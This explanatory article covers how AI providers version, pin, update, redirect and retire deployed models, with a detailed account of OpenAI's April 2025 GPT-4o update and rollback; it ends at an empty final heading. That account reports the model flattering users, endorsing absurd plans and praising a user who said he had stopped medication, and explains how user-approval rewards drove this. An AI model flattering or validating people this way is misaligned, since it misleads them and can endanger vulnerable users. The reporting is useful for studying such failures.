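# Overlapping generations of deployed AI models: pinned snapshots, silent updates and rollbacks

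## What a model version is, and what it means for versions to overlap

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are AI products that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a trained model, which the company replaces from time to time while keeping the product's name. The old model often stays in service after the new one is released, because other firms' software still uses it or because some users get the new model later than others. Occasionally a company withdraws a new model and returns to the old one. Population biologists say that generations overlap when older and younger ones live at the same time. Whether successive versions of an AI model overlap in this way matters to anyone who needs to know which model gave an answer, such as a programmer tracing a fault or a regulator reading a safety test.

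### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

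Post-training gives a model its behaviour. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people and existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely.

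A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Developers save many of them during training and can resume training from any of them, so a model's ancestry branches. Commercial developers rarely show these branches, but *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model for which the Allen Institute for AI released the checkpoints from all stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, lists three lines of descent from a single Olmo 3 base model. The institute optimised one line for explicit reasoning and one for conversation. It produced the third by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example responses.

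A "new version" can be a new network or an old one with further post-training. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates over the following year, each with new post-training and all under the same name. Even a small amount of post-training changes the weights and so produces a different checkpoint.

The industry uses "generation" loosely. Anthropic, for example, writes of "the Claude 4.6 generation", which covers several models. The comparison with biology requires a narrower definition, in which a generation is all the running copies of one checkpoint released into a product.

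### One checkpoint, many running copies

A popular service needs many copies of its model, so the provider loads the same checkpoint onto many groups of chips. Each group that holds a complete set of weights is a replica. The files are large; DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, takes up 805 gigabytes on disk. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists when a service has to load such a file: at first launch, when the service adds replicas to meet rising demand, when a machine fails, and when a request arrives for a model that the provider had cleared from memory to free capacity.

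A new replica can load its weights from a running replica instead of from storage. Zhu and colleagues built software that copies the weights as one block from a running replica's memory, then passes them from machine to machine along a chain. It loaded a set of new DeepSeek-V4-Pro replicas in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for the existing method. *Orbax* (2026), which documents a Google tool for saving and loading checkpoints, describes a similar way to reduce reads from storage in fleets of thousands of machines, where one group reads the checkpoint and broadcasts it to the others.

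Replicas of a release hold the same weights because they are all copied from a single saved checkpoint. The exception is when a host rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantization. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that an outside company hosting a model may serve a quantized or otherwise modified version while claiming it is equivalent to the original.

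Replicas do not correspond one-to-one with conversations. Successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) have to account for both facts when they ask, in *Where is the Mind?*, which part of a deployed AI system, if any, could count as a mind. How messages are distributed doesn't matter to the user while every server holds the same checkpoint, but during a version change some servers hold the old checkpoint and others hold the new one.

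### From a name to an answer

A request can reach a model through a product or through an API (application programming interface). When a person types into a product such as ChatGPT, the company's software decides which model receives the text, sometimes after the person has picked from a menu. Through the API, a developer's program sends requests straight to the provider and specifies a model in each request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

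The name does not lead directly to a set of weights. It leads to a service that puts together a serving configuration when the request comes in. In the list that Ristea and Mavroudis give, a configuration typically includes:

- the weights
- one or more system prompts, which are standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text
- a retrieval pipeline, which looks up documents for the model to draw on
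- classifiers that catch misuse
- inference parameters, such as how much randomness goes into the choice of words
- the hardware and the serving software

Any of these can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises fixed weights for each identifier but excludes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities). According to Anthropic, changes to these components occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and are the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to act differently. Other changes don't affect the answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for February 3, 2026 reports that GPT-5.2 had become about 40% faster for API customers, with the weights unchanged.

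### Fixed names and moving names

A snapshot is a checkpoint that a provider offers under its own identifier, usually one containing a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Pinning means requesting a snapshot by that identifier, so a program that requests gpt-4o-2024-08-06 keeps getting the August 2024 checkpoint after later ones come out. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point at a different checkpoint.

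An alias does not always point to the newest snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page matches gpt-4o with the August 2024 snapshot, although it also lists one from November. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company moved aliases to the latest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. A developer who used an alias during that week could still get the older model.

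The form of a name doesn't show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic dropped the dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. According to its documentation, claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, and an updated version gets a new identifier, though many developers took the shorter names for aliases. At OpenAI, the undated gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

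Ristea and Mavroudis compare such names with those in Git, the system in which most programmers keep the history of their code. A Git branch is a name that moves forward as programmers add work, much like an alias. A tag marks a fixed point, such as a release, but only by convention, since people can move or delete it. Git calculates a commit hash from the content itself, so different content gives a different hash. A model snapshot's name is most like a tag. OpenAI chose the date in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as a label, and customers who cannot see the weights have to trust that the label still refers to the same weights.

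### How providers bring in and withdraw versions

A rollout is a gradual switch of users or servers from one version to another. For example, OpenAI began a rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Until a rollout ends, two people who open the same product at the same time may get different models.

An A/B test compares two versions by giving them to different users. Before a launch, OpenAI lets a small number of ChatGPT users try the candidate model and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which side-by-side answers they prefer, and how they use the product. During the test, the product contains two generations.

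A silent update changes what is served under a model name without notifying users. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI moved chat-latest, the alias that tracks the model in ChatGPT, to a newer model. This would have been a silent update if OpenAI had not recorded it in its changelog. Ristea and Mavroudis regard unannounced changes as a routine part of running hosted AI and do not assume any intent to deceive.

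A rollback withdraws an update and returns users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

A provider retires a model when it stops serving it. The model is deprecated from the day the provider announces the retirement date until that date. For example, OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 would shut down on January 14, 2027, and developers can use it during the three months between. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep access after the shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

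### Discrete and overlapping generations

*Generation Length* (Allendorf and Ryman, 2026), a review of how geneticists measure the time between generations, defines generations as discrete when each one fully replaces the last before reproduction happens again. Annual plants are the usual example, because the parents set seed and die within the year, before the next year's plants grow. Generations overlap when individuals born at different times can reproduce at the same time, as humans do. Human parents are about 27 on average when a child is born, and most live for decades more alongside their children and grandchildren.

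Allendorf and Ryman estimate that perhaps 90% of species have overlapping generations, and they question whether even annual plants have separate ones. Many annuals leave dormant seeds in the soil, so seeds from different years can sprout together.

Two generations of an AI model overlap if copies of both checkpoints answer requests during the same period. The overlap may last a day, as in a quick rollout, or years, as when a provider keeps selling a pinned snapshot alongside its successors. Generations would be discrete only if the provider stopped every copy of the old checkpoint before any copy of the new one answered a request, and never restarted the old one. All users would then be using the same weights at any moment.

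The analogy is loose in one respect that matters for the formal population models, because running copies of an AI model do not breed. The developer's training process produces the next generation. But generations are easier to tell apart in AI models than in animals. Allendorf and Ryman write that where animals of all ages breed together, there is no such thing as a "generation", because births spread out over time and no line separates one cohort from the next. Each running copy of an AI model comes from one identifiable checkpoint, so the provider can in principle sort every copy into its generation, however many generations are running at once.

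### Coexistence, changed behaviour and blending

People who say that a model "changed" or that versions are "mixed" may mean coexistence, in which two or more checkpoints are in service during the same period. They may also mean that behaviour changed under one name, which can happen without coexistence, for instance when a provider rewrites the system prompt for everybody at once.

Developers can also truly blend checkpoints by averaging their weights to make one new model, a technique known as merging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, starts with the simplest one, the arithmetic mean of all the available checkpoints. The averaged model can perform worse than the best of those checkpoints, because some interfere with others. A more careful procedure therefore adds a checkpoint only if doing so improves the averaged model's performance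 on test data held back from training.

The Korean model A.X K2 is a recent case. Its developers made the base model they released from the last six checkpoints of pre-training, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). In symbols,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_6\theta_6$$

where each $\theta_i$ is a full set of weights and the shares $w_i$ add up to one, with larger shares for the later checkpoints. The six lay close together, within about 8 billion tokens (word fragments) of training out of several trillion, and the average consistently beat each of them taken singly.

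This blending took place before release and produced one checkpoint. A rollout that has reached a tenth of users keeps the old and new weights separate, with that tenth getting answers from the new weights and everyone else from the old.

To tell these situations apart, it helps to ask which checkpoints were serving at the same time, whether the public name changed when the model did, and whether a user could tell which checkpoint answered.

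The answers can differ, as they did on August 6, 2026, when the model behind the name chat-latest changed but the name stayed the same. Several generations were in service that day, including the month-old GPT-5.6 Sol and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Developers could learn of the switch from the changelog, but the entry gave no dated identifier for either the old checkpoint or the new one.

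## Version catalogues: how pinned snapshots keep old models running beside new ones

When a provider lets customers pin a snapshot, it has to keep that checkpoint running after newer ones come out. OpenAI publishes release dates and shutdown dates for the models in its API, so anyone can work out which generations were in service on a particular day.

### OpenAI's models on November 18, 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. A day later, developers could still send requests to two GPT-4o snapshots from 2024, although OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The table below shows the main text models in service on November 18, with any shutdown dates OpenAI had announced by that day. The release dates come from OpenAI's API changelog, except those of the 2024 models, which come from the models' identifiers. For older models with no shutdown date, the table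 also relies on a list that a developer posted in July 2026 in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Model | Release date | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o (August snapshot) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o (November snapshot) | November 20, 2024 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 |
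| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | None announced |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 24, 2026 | April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 17, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 17, 2026 | April 1, 2027 |
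| GPT-5.5 | April 24, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 9, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26, 2026 | None announced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | None announced |

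The oldest and newest of these 26 models came out 852 days apart, or about two years and four months. The gap had been wider a month earlier. A GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023 was due to stay in the API until October 23, 2026, more than three weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, a model more than three years newer, became available.

OpenAI does not retire its models in the order it released them. It scheduled o3 and GPT-5 to shut down in December 2026, a month before the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 nano has a shutdown date, but GPT-5.2, released three months earlier, does not. Lifespans also vary widely. GPT-4o mini will have been available for 910 days when it shuts down, while GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model released in January 2026, was scheduled to last 190 days.

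The table leaves out the "pro" models because a separate identifier does not always mean separate weights. OpenAI describes GPT-5 pro as a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing power to think harder, and recommends a setting on GPT-6.1 Sol as its replacement. A catalogue also cannot show how much each model is used, and some of the older snapshots may have received very few requests.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 19 Claude models as available on November 18, including six versions of Opus. They spanned 406 days, from the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot of September 29, 2025, to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. That is less than half of OpenAI's span.

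### Notice periods and shutdown

OpenAI lists each model as active (with no announced end date), deprecated or shut down. It emails developers when it deprecates a model they use, and their programs can also look up the shutdown date through the API.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, such as those for programming or chat. Models with "preview" in their names may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice where safety or compliance requires it.

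OpenAI gave GPT-5 users six months' notice, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 users only three months, and its announcement cites no safety or compliance concern. A customer who had planned around the six-month minimum would have had half the expected time to test a replacement. OpenAI recommends that users of both models switch to GPT-6 Luna, which is about two years newer than GPT-4o.

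Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In January 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 six months, but each of its 2026 notices with a fixed retirement date gave between 60 and 62 days. Its documentation has a "legacy" state for models that no longer receive updates and may soon be deprecated. For active models, Anthropic gives the earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release.

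Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it acknowledges that users must migrate and researchers lose access to models they are studying. In a 2026 email that developers copied into the thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI announced 29 shutdowns for July and October, which it said would improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Some developers in the thread rejected these reasons. One wrote that customers had spent a disproportionate amount of time adapting the old models to their needs, and that removing a model people depend on does not make it more reliable.

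Announced shutdown dates can change. The same email gave July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for a speech model, the March 2025 snapshot of GPT-4o mini TTS. Developers objected that its December 2025 successor did not follow instructions properly. In November OpenAI still listed the March snapshot as usable, with a new shutdown date of January 6, 2027.

Nor does a shutdown date prove that the last copy has stopped, since some customers may keep a model running on dedicated capacity.

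### Fine-tuned models

Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training one of the provider's snapshots further on their own examples to produce a new checkpoint. OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as the model they came from. One reason may be that a common method of fine-tuning leaves the original weights untouched and stores the customer's training as a small set of additional weights. These cannot run without the original model, so the provider has to keep the original weights loaded to keep the customer's version working.

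OpenAI used to be more generous with fine-tuned models. According to its list in *Deprecation notice*, the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo left the public API on September 13, 2024, but private versions fine-tuned from it could run until October 23, 2026, about two years longer.

OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. Existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. The four models that OpenAI marked in July as still open to fine-tuning all shut down on January 14, so a version trained at the start of January will last less than two weeks.

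### Aliases that move

A developer in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, recalled that OpenAI moved the gpt-4o alias from the May 2024 snapshot to the August one about a month after the August release. The alias never moved to the November snapshot. The developer guessed that this was because the November model behaved more like ChatGPT and lacked a feature called predicted outputs, so a switch could have broken programs that used the alias. Most of the other aliases on the developer's list had only ever had one snapshot.

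On January 13, 2026, OpenAI moved five aliases for audio and video models to snapshots from the previous month. It named the earlier snapshots in the changelog so that developers who preferred the old behaviour could pin them. Both generations were then available, and developers who used an alias got the newer one.

The alias chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, offers no such choice. OpenAI launched it on May 5, 2026, and the changelog has later entries for it on these dates:

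- May 28
- June 24
- August 6
- October 7
- November 24

The May 28 entry repeats the launch wording, so it is less clear that the model changed that day. OpenAI explicitly describes the other four as updates. The gaps between entries range from 23 to 62 days. On November 18, the alias had pointed to the same model for six weeks.

OpenAI's documentation page *Chat Latest* has a list of snapshots for developers who want to lock in a version, but the only name on it is chat-latest. After November 24, a developer who preferred the October model had no identifier for requesting it. The group of users that the alias follows has also changed. In June it pointed to the "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and from August it pointed to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

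Earlier chat aliases carried a version number, which made them look more stable than they were. OpenAI changed the model behind gpt-5.2-chat-latest on February 10, 2026. It launched gpt-5.3-chat-latest on March 3 and changed the model behind it 13 days later. But each numbered alias stayed in service after the next one came out, so developers could still use a chat model from each recent version. The changelog lists no further change to gpt-5.2-chat-latest, which was due to remain available until August 10, five months after its successor appeared. Now that chat-latest is the only alias, developers lose access to the previous chat model each time OpenAI updates it.

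### Pinning the newest models

GPT-5.5 has a dated snapshot, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but later models appear not to. OpenAI's pages *GPT-5.6 Sol* and *GPT-6 Astra* each list a single undated identifier under "Snapshots". Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026), a guide for website owners, found the same on OpenAI's other GPT-6 pages. It adds that OpenAI does not say whether the model behind an undated identifier can change.

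The heading suggests that these names are fixed, and so far OpenAI has given its announced improvements new numbers. For example, it released GPT-6.1 Sol only a week after GPT-6 Sol and kept both. Anthropic goes further by explicitly promising fixed weights. OpenAI's names come with no date or such promise, so if answers change, its customers have less evidence of whether the model changed.

A dated name does not guarantee that a model's behavior will stay the same. On March 13, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns a picture into a form the model can process. The model has a dated snapshot, but OpenAI did not issue a new one for the fix. On September 25, it fixed an image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, again keeping their existing names, but this time it advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI did not say whether either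 fix altered the weights. Customers have to test a pinned model themselves to find out whether it still behaves as before.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gives API customers no dated identifiers for its regular models. Its *Change Log* records at least ten changes to the model behind the name deepseek-chat between May 2024 and April 2026, two of them a week apart in September 2025. DeepSeek does label its checkpoints, but when it upgraded its Flash model to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 on October 17, 2026, it told developers to keep using the name deepseek-flash, which now pointed to the new version.

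This is closer to one whole generation replacing another, at least within DeepSeek's own API, but old and new versions can still overlap. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek switched the name deepseek-v4-flash to a new version of V4 Flash with the same architecture and size but new post-training. It did not change the models in its app and website that day. In September it kept V4 Pro in the API alongside the newer V4.1 Flash because users had asked for it. DeepSeek has also published the weights of many of its models, so other companies can keep running those versions after DeepSeek replaces them.

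### The same model on another platform

Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and they may retire them on their own schedules. Microsoft normally keeps a generally available model on Azure for 18 months. As of June 2026, it planned to retire GPT-4.1 from Azure on October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's own shutdown date. In its separate cloud for US government customers, Microsoft planned as of May 2026 to keep GPT-4.1 until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI's shutdown.

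Anthropic likewise warns that Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud that Google manages set their own retirement dates for Claude. A company's catalogue may therefore list a model as retired while other platforms still offer it.

Azure customers choose how each of their deployments changes version. A deployment is a customer's own installation of a model, which the customer's programs refer to by name. Microsoft's documentation for the government service lists three policies: the deployment can move when Azure adopts a new default version, move only when its current version expires, or never move automatically. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default, and customers can switch back to the old version until Microsoft retires it.

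Under the first two policies, the deployment's name works like an alias. When a version retires, Microsoft rolls out the automatic upgrades region by region, so two customers with the same settings can be on different generations for a time.

### Refusal and redirection

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse requests that name a retired model. Anthropic returns a "404 not found" error. Requests that use an alias for a retired model are refused too. When Anthropic retired the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot on November 30, 2026, the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 stopped working instead of being redirected to Sonnet 4.6.

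Google often redirects requests for one model to another. On November 2, 2026, it announced that from December 1 it would send requests for gemini-2.5-flash to gemini-3.5-flash-lite and requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. Google charges for these requests at the new model's rates.

Redirection keeps many programs running, but they may not work as before. Google warned developers that the replacements for the 2.5 models handle function calling differently and no longer accept some settings, including those that control randomness. The model name in a company's records can also become misleading. Entries for gemini-2.5-flash from November and December refer to different models, even though the company's code has not changed. If the provider refuses requests for a retired model instead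 of redirecting them, the failures make it obvious that the model is gone.

On September 18, 2026, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. To preserve capacity, it limited access to people who had already used them. It deprecated gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro 45 days later, and the redirection began only 29 days after that.

Google's newer models have sometimes lasted only weeks under their own names. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On October 8 it also redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Google had recommended 3.5 Flash in June to users of the retired Gemini 2.0 models, so developers who took that advice had their model changed again four months later. Google announced on December 1 that it would redirect Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4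 Carbon two weeks later, when Argon would be 63 days old.

These redirections are separate from Google's "latest" aliases, which Google always intended to point to different models over time. It switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Digital Matters reports that if a change to one of these aliases could break a program, Google promises two weeks' notice by email.

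Google does not redirect every retired model. It shut down the Gemini 2.0 Flash models on June 1, 2026, and told developers to use newer ones. Google says a request for a retired identifier on Google Cloud, a separate route to the same models, typically returns a 404 error. DeepSeek redirects some old names for compatibility. After it retired V4 Flash in September 2026, it temporarily sent requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash. On Azure, a retired model's deployments stop working if the customer has opted out of automatic upgrades, and otherwise move to a newer version.

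Preview names need particular care because a provider can redirect them to a later model. On March 9, 2026, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In May 2025, developers reported that requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 were also going to a later model, despite the March 25 date in the name.

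## OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, developers using OpenAI's API could pin a GPT-4o snapshot, but ChatGPT users who selected GPT-4o got whichever checkpoint OpenAI was serving under that name. OpenAI kept the same name in the menu when it released an update on April 24 and 25 and when it began restoring the earlier version on April 28. It reversed the update after finding that the new model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

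### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (quoted in Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times).

Users complained almost immediately. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) reported that when another user proposed selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT suggested investing $30,000. Some answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and whom ChatGPT praised for speaking the truth.

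OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier model, which took around 24 hours because, OpenAI explained, it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces an April 29 post in which Altman wrote that the rollback had started the night before, had reached all free users and would reach paying users "hopefully later today".

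ChatGPT's GPT-4o therefore went through these states:

| Period | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier version | Earlier prompt |
| April 24–25 | Earlier version for some users, new version for others | OpenAI has not published the details |
| April 25–27 | New version | Prompt used at launch |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | New version | Patched prompt |
| April 28–29 | New version for some users, earlier version for others | Patched prompt on the new version |
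| After the rollback | Earlier version | OpenAI has not published the details |

OpenAI served two generations of GPT-4o to ordinary users at once for about a day during the rollout and again for about a day during the rollback. When Altman posted on April 29, free users were back on the earlier model, while some paying customers were still on the one OpenAI was withdrawing. For roughly three days between the rollout and the rollback, everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had the same weights. The Sunday patch changed the model's behaviour during those days without adding a second checkpoint.

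Opinions differed on how much a new system prompt could reduce the model's sycophancy. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that a company cannot simply switch off sycophancy once training has put it in a model's weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, similarly said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model something as subtle as how to disagree gracefully.

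But the prompt may have contributed to the original problem. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In its detailed account of May 2, OpenAI doesn't mention this and looks for the cause in training. OpenAI published no measurements from before and after the patch, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the prompt and how much from the weights.

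### Which version came back

OpenAI said it had returned to the previous version of GPT-4o but did not give its date or identifier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees called the withdrawn version HH and the restored one GG, and that GG dated from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead identifies the restored version as the November 2024 snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20.

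The Times account is more likely to be right. It relies on people inside the company, and it fits OpenAI's word "previous", since OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT twice between November and April. The public name revealed so little that two publications could disagree by four months about which model hundreds of millions of people were using.

GG was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because the March update had made the model better at maths, science and coding, and rolling back further would have lost those gains. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior". That may well be true compared with HH, but it does not mean that the rollback removed the sycophancy.

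GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The article does not sort the cases by model version. An outsider would have to sort them by conversation date, and for April 24, 25, 28 or 29 the date would not show which checkpoint had answered.

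Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told users that they had received answers from the faulty model. OpenAI's two public statements describe the fault in general terms, and neither mentions notifying affected users or marking their old conversations.

### Six updates under one name

OpenAI's May 2 account did not list the five major GPT-4o updates it counted, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have six entries that fit:

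| Date of entry | Changes OpenAI described |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | Users tended to prefer the new version |
| September 3, 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and updates to memory |
| November 20, 2024 | More natural writing and better work with uploaded files |
| January 29, 2025 | More recent training data, better image analysis, stronger maths and science, more emojis |
| March 27, 2025 | Better coding and instruction-following, fewer emojis |
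| April 25, 2025 | Better timing in saving memories, stronger science and maths, more "proactive" conversation |

OpenAI may have left out the April update because it had just withdrawn it. Or it may have counted April and left out September, because the count covered updates "focused on changes to personality and helpfulness" and the September entry mentions only files and memory.

The dates are those of the announcements, and the models could arrive earlier. Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) quotes an August 12 post in which OpenAI told users that the new GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT "since last week", so the update was silent until then. OpenAI also couldn't say much about what had changed, and wrote in the release notes that it was still researching how to measure and describe differences in a model's behaviour.

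The November update went to "all paid tiers". It is unclear from the entry whether or when free users received it. ChatGPT may therefore have run two generations of GPT-4o for some time after November 20, with free users still on the older one.

The updates also came closer together. The January entry came 70 days after the November one, the March entry 57 days later, and the April entry 29 days after that. OpenAI has not said whether it built each new version from the last or built all of them separately from a common base model.

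### How OpenAI made the April update

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to the training process independently, combines the ones that help and then evaluates the combined model. For the April update, the adjustments included better use of user feedback, changes related to memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

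One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified formula shows how that can happen. Suppose the training procedure scores each practice answer by adding up several ratings:

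$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each $r_i$ is the rating from one signal, and $w_i$ is the weight the reward gives that signal. These weights are separate from the weights inside the model. OpenAI has not published its actual formula or numbers, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose there are only two signals. The primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, and training favours frankness. Two proposed changes would each shift 10% of the total weight from the primary signal to the thumbs signal. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would have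 approved both. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

The real update also included better memory and fresher data, so it changed more than the reward. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The employees who spoke to the Times blamed feedback more directly. They said OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

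### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI made many candidate versions and chose a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. It then gave these to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the Times. During the tests, OpenAI was serving several candidates to the public alongside the existing model.

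None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help from a model. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it mainly used them to track progress, and they could not directly block a launch. It was also researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

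The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users approved of, and the test then measured user approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on both the reward and the test.

OpenAI also has staff talk to each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI later wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. A member of the team said they had thought HH felt off, and the Times describes the model as too eager to prolong conversations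 and validate users.

Both accounts can be true if nobody raised the concern under that name in the formal review. Either way, OpenAI weighed a warning against good test scores and favourable user data and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

### What API customers received

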